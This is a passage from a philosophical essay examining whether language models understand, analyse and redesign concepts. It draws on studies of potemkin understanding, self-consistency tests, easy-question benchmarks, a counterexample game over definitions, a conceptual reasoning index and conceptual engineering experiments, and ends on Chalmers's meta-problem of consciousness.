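If changing an irrelevant detail of a case changes the hospital system's diagnosis, the doctor learns of a flaw she couldn't have found from its 95% test score. Such inconsistency matters on any account of understanding. To b-understand inflation, a chatbot has to behave consistently like someone who understands it, including in cases no examiner thought of. On the structural view, the chatbot should use the same internal model of the subject each time, so a flaw in that model should cause similar mistakes wherever the chatbot uses it. Critics such as Searle assume for the sake of argument that the machine's answers are perfect, and deny that this is enough for understanding. If real chatbots misapply concepts they explain well, critics hardly need the Chinese room argument to deny that chatbots understand those concepts.

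### Why exams work for people

No exam can cover everything about a concept, but Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand any given concept in only a few ways. For example, a student who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a teacher can detect the misunderstanding with one or two questions.

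To put this formally, let X be the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't, and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest possible set S of texts from X for which the following holds for every interpretation f that a human being might have:

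if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

People's understanding of a concept can be tested with a set of questions that they would all answer correctly only if they understood it. But if language models can misunderstand concepts in ways that no human does, a model might answer all of those questions correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

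They conclude that an exam made for people is a valid test of a machine only if machines misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. This is slightly too strong, because an exam would also be valid if it happened to catch all the misunderstandings that machines have and people don't. But examiners have little reason to expect that, because they have had centuries to learn how pupils go wrong and only a few years to learn how models do.

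### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to judge whether something was an example of the concept, to write an example that met certain conditions, and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The "potemkin rate" is how often a model failed these tasks for concepts it had defined correctly.

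For the first task the researchers adjust the rate, because a model could get half the judgements right by guessing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model defines a concept correctly and then misjudges 60 out of 200 examples. It was wrong 30% of the time, and the researchers double this:

2 × 60/200 = 0.60

On this scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. Suppose a model gets 60 of 200 questions wrong. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, it would have got half its guesses right, so the 60 wrong answers suggest that it guessed on 120 questions, or 60% of them. This is why the error rate is doubled. The researchers don't double the rate for writing or editing, because a model couldn't get half of those tasks right by guessing. Sixty faulty poems out of 200 would give a rate of 0.30.

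The rates were 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing. Only the first rate had been doubled, so the models misjudged about 27% of the examples and failed 40% of the writing and editing tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. But it halves all three rates, which makes the models look better at writing and editing than they were.

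The essay's other objections are better. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people. The researchers also didn't give people the same tasks. They list mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but selected examples don't show how often people would fail. The researchers also tried a stricter standard, which required a model to judge several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that met it were only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right, which is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to memorised definitions.

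Some of the tasks also require more than understanding the concept. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To write an example, a model might have had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly four Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. An economics student who understood the concept might need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the writing or editing tasks about psychological biases. Claude did much worse at judging whether people posting on a Reddit forum showed those biases, getting about 31% wrong. Three psychologists voted on the right answer in each case, so some of these errors may have been reasonable disagreements.

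### Whether the answers fit together

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no settled idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model what it had written and asked whether it was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than chance.

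Mancoridis and colleagues take this to show that models' representations of concepts are incoherent. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, contradicted themselves only about 2% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed the main tasks roughly as often as the other models. Incoherence can't explain most of its failures, so they must have come from stable misconceptions, disagreement with the graders, or trouble with the extra conditions.

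In another test, each model wrote new questions related to an exam question it had got right, answered them and marked its own answers. It also marked versions of the answers into which it had deliberately put a subtle mistake. About a third of the time, o3-mini's marks didn't match whether it had put a mistake in the answer. The LessWrong essay describes it as puzzling that models can be so coherent on one test and so incoherent on the other. This may be partly because the second test also requires skill at making and spotting small mistakes, which even a good teacher can miss.

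*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) looked for coherence by using three tasks to measure how similar people found 30 things, 15 of them tools and 15 of them reptiles or amphibians. In the first task, people listed the features of each thing, and others checked which of the listed features it had. In the second, people saw a word such as "cobra" and chose which of two other words was closer to it in meaning. In the third, they rated the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

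Each task yields a map on which similar things lie close together. The map from Belgian students who listed features in Dutch accounted for 96% of the variation in distances on the map from Americans who chose between words in English. The other two comparisons between people's maps gave 84% and 72%. When GPT-3 did the same tasks, the map from its ratings of pairs accounted for less than half of the variation in its other two maps. Another model, FLAN-T5 XXL, didn't reliably separate reptiles from tools when it rated pairs. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people's answers in all three tasks come from a common core of meaning, which the models may have lacked.

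These figures probably overstate the contrast. The human maps pool many people's answers, which hides each person's inconsistencies. Agreement between GPT-3's feature lists and word choices was 72%, the same as the lowest human figure, so its main problem was with ratings. It may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale.

Those models are long out of date, but what a model seems to know about a concept still depends on the task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that when 21 newer models listed properties of abstract concepts, they mentioned internal states, such as feelings, less often than people do and abstract properties more often. Larger models were no closer to people. When the models rated concepts instead, they did reasonably well, and two of them contained internal features that matched the relevant categories. These results don't show that any model contradicted itself.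 A model that lists the properties of justice without mentioning how injustice feels has left out something that people think of, but it hasn't said anything false.

### Knowing without doing

No one appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin test on the leading models of 2026. The closest recent work concerns other people's beliefs. A direct question might ask whether a shopper knows that the milk in a sealed carton is sour, and an applied question might ask whether she will buy it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one set of stories, a Llama model got 99.4% of the direct questions right, but only 27.5% of the questions about what people would do or whether it was reasonable. This looks like a large gap between having a concept and using it, but it almost disappeared for some models on a second set of stories. On a third set, a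 Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at the direct questions. Different prompts also recovered part of the lost accuracy.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers three explanations for gaps like this. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent what it needs without connecting this to its behavior. If a different prompt closes the gap, the first explanation is wrong for those questions. The second would fit evidence that models use what they know about beliefs only when a story resembles a standard psychological test. A model may then give the standard answer even when a change to the story makes that answer wrong.

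The same work notes that people also find it hard to turn knowledge into action. Someone may know all the rules of chess and still be unable to play out three moves in their head. They do better with a board in front of them, and a model can likewise do better with a tool that keeps track of the pieces.

### Sixteen easy answers in a row

Psychologists have long had to judge from uneven performance whether someone has a concept. A patient who can't name a hammer after a stroke may still show how to use one, so a doctor wouldn't conclude that she no longer knows what it is. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) describes the tests that scientists have developed for such patients, and for animals and infants, as a toolbox for evaluating AI. The speaker suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural mind, and that these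 patterns draw attention to features of human thought that researchers have mostly overlooked and that may be essential to what people mean by "concept".

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured one form of this unevenness in *Humanity's First Exam* by giving 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

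The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the exam's stricter standard, a model passes a family of questions only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries. The five models passed 85.8% of families on average, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the highest-scoring model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

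One can use these figures to check whether the errors were random. If a model got each answer right with a probability of 97%, regardless of the question, it would pass a family with a probability of

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

Even a model with 98% accuracy would pass only about 72% of families if its errors were spread randomly across them. All five models passed a larger share, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. But all five could solve every family when one success in four tries was enough.

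Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. If a person overlooks a faint wisp of steam and miscounts the mugs, we don't conclude that she lacks the concept of a mug or of four, and many of the models' errors may likewise come from misperception rather than a missing concept.

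The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers started from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, and kept those where a failure would look absurd. People get easy questions wrong too. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text questions that need no specialist knowledge, nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers once wrote on their website that people outscored every model, but they have since crossed this out.

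Kelly and colleagues contrast the errors with what AI has done in mathematics. They cite its contribution in 2026 to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. They also cite a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The contrast suggests that models don't acquire abilities in the order people do. Children learn to count long before they learn number theory, so a child who recited a proof but couldn't count would be repeating someone else's work. But a model that proves something nobody has proved before has no earlier proof to repeat, so its failure to count mugs reliably doesn't show that it can't understand prime numbers. For the same reason, even a brilliant proof gives very little assurance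 that the model will count the mugs correctly.

### Slips, misconceptions and missing concepts

Asking the same question again can help show what an error means. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved everyday reasoning problems, such as working out where Chicago is relative to someone who faces it and then turns right, and later retried the ones they had got wrong. Their second answers were moderately consistent with their first, so some of the errors were probably slips, while others reflected something more stable.

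A stable error may come from a misconception. Some children subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so they think that 52 − 37 is 25 and 41 − 18 is 37. *MalruleLib* (2026) treats such misconceptions as wrong procedures that a student follows consistently. A teacher who works out the procedure can predict the child's next wrong answer. The child partly grasps the concept of subtraction, as Burge's patient partly grasps the concept of arthritis.

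A missing concept would look different from a slip or a wrong concept. Suppose a chatbot always defines a haiku correctly, always accepts any three-line poem about nature as one, and always writes haikus with six syllables in each line. No single idea of a haiku, right or wrong, could produce all three behaviors, so the chatbot would seem to have a separate habit for each task. Repeating a question would help with a slip, but not here, because the chatbot's answer wouldn't change. A teacher who knew how it judged poems also couldn't predict how it would write them.

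Scattered errors are therefore ambiguous unless researchers repeat the same question to see whether the error is stable, and test the same concept in different tasks to see whether the stable answers conflict. Mancoridis and colleagues compared tasks but didn't check whether errors were stable, since in the writing tasks they usually judged a single response from each model for each concept. Their definition of an interpretation also doesn't allow for slips, because it assigns each text one fixed verdict. Kelly and colleagues repeated their questions but didn't check whether a model that miscounted objects in a picture could define or explain counting.

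Some older models came close to behaving as if they lacked a concept. BERT's success at judging arguments disappeared when researchers removed verbal cues, and GPT-4o rejected many of its own examples, though some of these may have been mistakes that it correctly rejected on a second look. Nobody seems to have found this pattern in the leading models of 2026. Their errors on easy questions are concentrated in certain families of questions, as one would expect from a real weakness, but they answer the same questions correctly on other tries. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, this is more like a weak hold than an absence of understanding.

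A better test would ask a model to define a concept such as Pareto optimality, judge examples of it, write examples and correct faulty ones. Each task would be repeated many times with different wording. People would need to do the same tasks, since no one knows how many economics students who can define Pareto optimality could fill in that three-by-three table on the first attempt.

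## Whether language models can analyse and redesign concepts

Philosophers who analyse or redesign a concept have to do more than apply it. A model that could define Pareto optimality, judge examples of it and correct faulty ones would only be applying a concept that economists had already worked out. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates answers with a case in which a friend lends you a weapon, goes mad and asks for it back. Returning it wouldn't be just, so the definition fails. This exchange requires someone to propose a definition, someone to think of a case that it gets wrong, and both to judge that case without relying on the definition.

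Redesigning a concept also requires a judgement about its purpose. The economists who devised core inflation had to decide whether it would help central banks, and they could not have settled that with counterexamples.

### The argument from thought experiments

One argument that AI systems could do conceptual analysis starts from how people recognise things. Someone may know a chair when she sees one but be unable to define "chair". In this she resembles a neural network that distinguishes pictures of chairs from other pictures, since nobody can extract a definition from the network either. She can also apply her concepts to things she only imagines. If she imagines a black raven turning grey, she will still call it a raven, so being black isn't part of what she means by the word.

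On this view, a system only needs to be able to suppose that something is the case, apply its usual concepts to the supposed situation, and think of definitions and cases to try in order to test a definition. These general abilities are enough for it to do philosophy, possibly better than people, without being taught how. It can hardly do philosophy at all if it lacks them.

The argument leaves open whose concept the system would be analysing. Its defender can say that a person's confident verdict about the grey raven is never wrong, because it only expresses how they are disposed to use the word. But if a chatbot is disposed to use "game" slightly differently from other users of English, its verdicts will be right about its own concept and wrong about theirs. Burge's patient is wrong about his arthritis even though he is just as confident as the person judging the raven.

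It is also unclear what a system should do when people's verdicts conflict. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. You can take both boxes or only the closed one, and the predictor put the million in only if it expected you to leave the open box. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about which to choose. A defender of the argument can say that the two sides are answering slightly different questions, one about the best decision in this situation and the other about what the best general way of making decisions would recommend. Even if that is right, somebody has to discover it, and the ability to apply ordinary concepts to imagined cases may not be enough to do so. That ability is also not enough to judge whether a concept is worth having.

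### The Counterexample Game

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models attack and repair definitions of ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "weed", "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each word. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model described a situation that the definition would get wrong, another copy revised the definition, and the process repeated. The reviser had instructions not to switch to another concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 took both roles for ten rounds. In another, three models from different companies alternated at random for fifty rounds.

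One chain began with "A game is an activity done for fun." The attacking model described a professional poker player who is stressed and isn't enjoying the game. Poker is still a game, so the definition is too narrow. All five human judges accepted this counterexample, and so did Opus when it acted as a judge.

The repaired definition evidently required rules, because the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people rejected the counterexample, saying that make-believe without rules isn't a game. The fifth thought it could plausibly be called one. Opus accepted the counterexample, appealing to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Opus isn't obviously wrong, since children do talk about playing a game of pirates. But a model that revises the definition to include such play may have to drop the rules it has just added.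 "Game" is also notoriously hard to define. Wittgenstein used it as his example of a concept whose instances share only overlapping similarities, though Bernard Suits later defended a definition.

The human judges were Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy. They read 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus chains and on average accepted 32% of them, while Opus accepted 60%. The judges differed from Opus in 108 of their 300 individual verdicts, and in 96 of these they rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. It follows that they agreed with Opus in 47% of verdicts on the counterexamples it accepted (84 of 180) and 90% of verdicts on those it rejected (108 of 120).

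Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Drucker and Mahowald correct for that with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges who accepted 32% and 60% of counterexamples at random would agree 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.68 × 0.40 ≈ 46% of the time. People and Opus actually agreed 64% of the time, which gives

κ ≈ (0.64 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464) ≈ 0.33

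The kappas for pairs of people ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 and averaged 0.27. Opus therefore agreed with individual philosophers about as much as they agreed with one another, but it was much more lenient.

The human judges often had good reasons to disagree. One definition said that to accuse is "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three judges accepted the counterexample. A fourth thought the remark was an accusation and fit the definition. The fifth pointed out that the definition was ambiguous, since it could mean saying that someone did a thing that is in fact wrong, or saying that what they did was wrong.

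### Longer definitions

Opus also rated the definitions. In the fifty-round chains, their accuracy improved slightly over the first two rounds and then stopped improving, while their average length grew from 11 words to 95. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. When Opus played both sides, it judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid but only 17–30% of those in the second half of the chain. Showing the models all the earlier rounds didn't help. The models also repeatedly added and removed some requirements. For example, the requirement that an expert must understand the principles of a subject appeared and disappeared about four times per chain.

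The definitions' accuracy had levelled off long before valid counterexamples became scarce, and the definitions increasingly resembled lists of special cases, so the scarcity does not show that they were nearly perfect. Part of the problem was that the procedure required a repair in every round, whether or not the counterexample was valid. For example, one definition said that neighbours live in close proximity, and the attacking model objected that a rural family's nearest neighbour might live two miles away. Everyone, including Opus, rejected this objection because two miles can be close in the countryside. A philosopher would have defended the definition, but the reviser had to change it.

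A better version of the game would let the reviser reject counterexamples, but the benefit would be limited because Opus accepts too many of them. If the game had kept only the early counterexamples that Opus accepted, the share that people also accepted would have risen from 32% to 47%, so revisers would still have spent about half their time on bad counterexamples.

Drucker and Mahowald contrast the models with philosophers, whose analyses of causation, for example, have improved over decades. They didn't test people under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether a philosopher who had to answer fifty objections in a row would do better. Philosophers' definitions of knowledge also became long and intricate after Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963.

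Opus 4.5 was good at finding what was wrong with a simple definition but much worse at improving a complicated one. These results don't fit the claim that a system either can do philosophy or can hardly do it at all.

### Rating arguments instead of answers

Researchers can check a model's mathematics against a proof, but they have nothing similar for most philosophical questions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, published a combined score for reasoning about questions that people can't settle by evidence or proof and have to argue about. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and at Anthropic, and they want AI systems to help with questions of this kind about the risks of AI. The index has three parts:

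| Part | What the model does | What the score measures | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates 1,461 arguments against 560 position texts | Agreement with experts, who gave 2,140 ratings | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | States probabilities and preferences | Consistency, using 567 checked constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory | Correct answers | 20% | About 100 |

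Random guessing scores 0 on the index, and the ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Top scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024.

LMCA relies on the idea that people can agree on how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Suppose Alice defends the theory for finite cases only, and Bob objects that it fails when the amount of welfare is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that his objection is irrelevant. The experts therefore rate how central, strong, correct and clear each objection is, among other things, and give it an overall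 mark from 0 to 1.

One position text in the dataset claims to derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thought that nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. Claude Opus 4 gave the critique 0.9. It correctly wrote that the premise describes a belief, but added that the premise smuggles in the "ought" anyway, which confuses a proposition with someone's attitude to it. A better critique attacks the second premise. To say that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is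 to say, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

In those 2025 tests, models that reasoned step by step before answering were hardly any better at judging critiques than models that didn't. Cooper and colleagues suspected that developers had trained such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to judging critiques. In a small 2026 test, reasoning had a clearer benefit for Opus 4.8, reducing its error in ranking critiques from 0.065 to 0.050, where 0 is perfect.

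### What agreement with experts shows

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average marks, multiplied by 100. Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, and ignores differences of scale. If the experts give three arguments 0, 0.3 and 0.9, and a model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the correlation is perfect, because each of the model's marks is 0.4 plus a third of the experts' mark. The model would therefore score 100 even though it gave 0.4 to an argument the experts considered worthless.

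The experts' marks seem to reflect more than their opinions about the conclusions. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, then discussed them for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a mark merely because others disagreed. Only three large disagreements remained. The raters also largely agreed on the strength of one critique, though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

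But the raters are a small group who work together, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Philosophers from another tradition might agree with each other just as closely but give different marks from these raters. Raters' opinions about a conclusion also sometimes affect their marks. One text argues that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique of this text appeals to the view that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off. Raters had to decide whether to judge this view by how plausible it first seems or to take account of the standard objections to it, and someone who found those objections unconvincing would give the critique a higher mark.

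A model might also agree with the experts for the wrong reasons. In the dataset, critiques by models are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from August 2026, found nearly the opposite problem in a small model, Qwen 3.6-27B. It gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the experts had marked 0.1 or lower, and to 10% of the human-written critiques they had marked that low. The difference may be partly because the researchers had used AI judges to pick some of the model-written critiques, including ones that the judges wrongly rated highly.

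After training on a few hundred of the experts' marks, the small model no longer gave any of the bad critiques 0.9 or more on the same test. The improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded, so the model hadn't merely memorised how good critiques are phrased. It may have learned to recognise good arguments, learned to use an existing ability to do so, or learned what these experts like. Agreement with the same experts can't distinguish these possibilities, but agreement with a new group could help.

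GPT-5 seemed to agree more with experts after they had thought harder. On the arguments that several people rated, its marks had an error of 0.169 against the average after discussion and 0.206 against Cooper's first marks. This would be expected if GPT-5 had responded to points that Cooper at first overlooked. But the evidence for that is weak, because an average of several people's marks is less erratic than one person's and the margins of error overlap.

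A model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. LMCA can therefore measure how close models are to these experts, but not whether models judge arguments better than they do.

### Consistency and decision theory

The other two parts of the index avoid this problem. ACCoRD tests whether separate copies of a model give compatible answers when asked for related probabilities or preferences. For example, the probability that chatbots both understand inflation and are conscious can't be higher than the probability that they understand inflation. If one copy answers 30% for understanding alone and another answers 40% for both, the model is inconsistent, whatever the right probabilities are. But a model that answered 50% to both questions would satisfy the constraint, so consistency alone is no sign of good judgement. Cooper and colleagues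 started with nearly 14,000 model-written constraints, and count only the 567 that they checked themselves.

DTBench concerns situations like Newcomb's problem, in which what an agent decides is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent will do. According to Epoch AI, 130 further questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether to take one box, don't count towards the score. The 407 that do count have answers which both sides can accept. For example, evidential decision theory recommends the action that one would expect to go best on learning that one had chosen it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, someone who takes only the closed box should expect

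0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

and someone who takes both should expect

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So the theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes, and the two together always contain $1,000 more than the closed one. People can agree on all of this without agreeing on which theory is correct.

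Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions in DTBench correctly, while guessing would get 40% right. This supports part of the argument from thought experiments, because it shows that a model can apply difficult concepts to strange imagined situations very reliably. However, decision theorists had already supplied both the concepts and the situations.

### Applying a redesigned concept

In 1955 Rudolf Carnap imagined giving a robot a definition and a description of something, and asking whether the definition applied. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, did this with GPT-4. He followed the philosopher Jennifer Nado, who proposes that conceptual engineers should design procedures for deciding what belongs to a category. In one prompt, Allen gave the model a definition and a short description from Wikipedia, and asked it to argue from the definition alone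 that the thing described belonged to the category. In a second prompt, he asked for a verdict based on that argument, and told the model to answer "negative" if it didn't have enough information.

Allen tested three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". For each concept he took 50 positive and 50 negative examples from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. GPT-4's classifications differed from the database's on only two to four of the 100 examples for each definition. Allen thought the database was wrong in 12 of the 18 mismatches. For instance, it listed a brown dwarf as a planet, while GPT-4 correctly classified it as not a planet. A conceptual engineer could use this procedure to test a definition on thousands of cases and read the model's explanations for any surprising results.

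But GPT-4's agreement with Wikidata doesn't show that it was applying the definitions. The International Astronomical Union's final definition of 2006 requires a planet to orbit the Sun, and only eight bodies satisfy it. GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 entries that Wikidata listed as planets, so it must have accepted at least 41 that the definition, read literally, excludes. This is defensible, since the astronomers were defining planets in our solar system and a sensible reader might take "the Sun" to mean "its star". Yet GPT-4 rejected the brown dwarf partly because nothing in the description indicated that it orbited the Sun. It seems to have relied mostly on the ordinary concept of a planet and used the new definition when the two agreed.

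The same problem arises with Sally Haslanger's definition of "woman", which requires that society subordinate a person because of bodily features that people take as signs of being female. GPT-4 declined to apply it to Waltraud Klasnic, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria, because the description did not mention her body or subordination. Allen counted this as the model's error. GPT-4 did misread one clause, treating her high office as a sign that she met a condition about subordinate positions. But its conclusion followed from its instructions, because the description lacked the information that the definition requires. It is stranger that GPT-4 applied the definition to 48 of the 50 women in the sample, since short biographies seldom mention whether someone is oppressed.

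These results are from October 2023, and newer models may follow definitions more strictly. To find out, researchers would have to test them on examples that fall under the new concept but not the old one, or the reverse, and mark the answers against the definition instead of a database.

### What philosophers wanted from a model

The tests described so far also give little evidence of whether a model can judge which concept serves a purpose. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) asked 21 philosophers at American universities how they work and whether language models could help. Those who had hardly used one tried GPT-4 during the interview. The philosophers called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". Some found them useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none thought they could reliably help with the more demanding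 parts of philosophy.

The philosophers complained mainly that the models were too neutral and detached, and that they were passive, waiting for instructions from users who might not yet know what they wanted. The philosophers said their own ideas usually begin when something bothers them, such as a term that seems to mix up two things or a conclusion that seems unethical. They then develop the idea in conversation with colleagues who listen charitably but are prepared to object. Ye and colleagues suggest that future models could act as interlocutors, monitors or respondents.

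A model that accepts every objection would be a poor colleague of this kind, and the revisers in the Counterexample Game behaved this way, though they were instructed to. But a model doesn't need purposes of its own to judge whether a concept serves someone else's. An economist can tell whether core inflation is useful to a central bank without working for one. Having something at stake may matter more for noticing that a concept is causing trouble. A pensioner who can't afford her groceries has a reason to object to a measure that leaves out food, while an assistant that waits for questions may never raise the point.

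### Understanding the method

Suppose a later model did all of this well, so that its counterexamples convinced philosophers, its definitions kept improving, and people adopted concepts it had proposed. It would then b-understand philosophical method, and on an ability-based account that would be enough for it to understand the method.

Someone who cares about internal structure would ask how the model reached its verdicts. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have written so much about lying, consent and knowledge that models may be able to define them well by drawing on that literature. Researchers could check this by inventing a concept, teaching it to a model through examples, and asking for an analysis. If the model did as well as it does with "to lie", it couldn't be repeating the literature. Interpretability researchers could also test whether the features that represent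 games when a model processes text about poker determine whether it classifies make-believe as a game.

Conscious experience could also matter, because philosophers often say that a case *seems* to them to be a game or not. The human judges' comments were often short reactions such as "classic!" and "seems totally fine", while Opus quoted clauses from the definition and suggested improvements. If a seeming is a conscious experience and Opus has none, it has no intuitions in this sense and can only work out what people would say. That might be enough for "game". Someone compiling a dictionary of a foreign language can record how its speakers use a word without sharing their reactions, and a correct record would be just as useful for testing a definition.

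Predicting what people would say is less useful for redesigning a concept than for analysing it, because a conceptual engineer wants people to say something different. A model that had only learned how people use "planet" would analyse the ordinary concept well, but would keep returning to that concept when asked to apply a new one, as GPT-4 appears to have done. Consistently applying an unfamiliar definition that conflicts with the word's usual meaning would therefore be better evidence of understanding than matching most people's verdicts.

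## Whether models can clarify concepts that depend on human thought and bias

Nobody had to ask why the judges in the Counterexample Game thought that poker is a game. Judgments about consciousness and free will are harder to use as evidence because they may be mistaken. Many people feel certain that no account of the brain could explain why pain hurts, or that they could have chosen differently even if everything up to that moment had been the same. A philosopher who wants to clarify these concepts has to decide whether to respect such convictions, which may require knowing what produces them.

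The Counterexample Game and the Conceptual Reasoning Index test how well models judge definitions and arguments. To help this philosopher, a model would also have to be right about how people think, including the mistakes they make.

### The meta-problem of consciousness

Chalmers's "hard problem" is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience. Even after scientists have explained how the brain tells colours apart, stores memories and controls speech, they can still ask why experience accompanies these processes. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) turns to explaining why people think there is a hard problem. He wants to explain "problem intuitions", dispositions to judge or say things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". Other examples are the judgements that Mary learns something when she first sees red,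 that a zombie is possible, and that what looks red to you might look green to me.

The meta-problem should be easier than the hard problem, because what people say about consciousness is a kind of behaviour, and cognitive scientists know how to look for the mechanisms behind behaviour. Chalmers also requires that the explanation not mention consciousness. "People find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling" might be true, but it leaves consciousness itself unexplained.

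One proposal is that experiences seem non-physical because people can't observe the workings of their own brains. The philosopher David Armstrong compared this to an illusion in which a cloth covers a woman's head, and the audience, not seeing a head, seems to see that she has none. Similarly, people who don't notice that their experiences are brain processes may think they notice that the experiences aren't brain processes. Chalmers objects that he may have no idea how the processes on his computer work, yet they don't seem non-physical to him. People can't observe the machinery behind their beliefs either, but the belief that Paris is in France doesn't seem mysterious in the way that pain does. He uses the example of belief against several proposals, because a good explanation has to show why only some mental states puzzle people.

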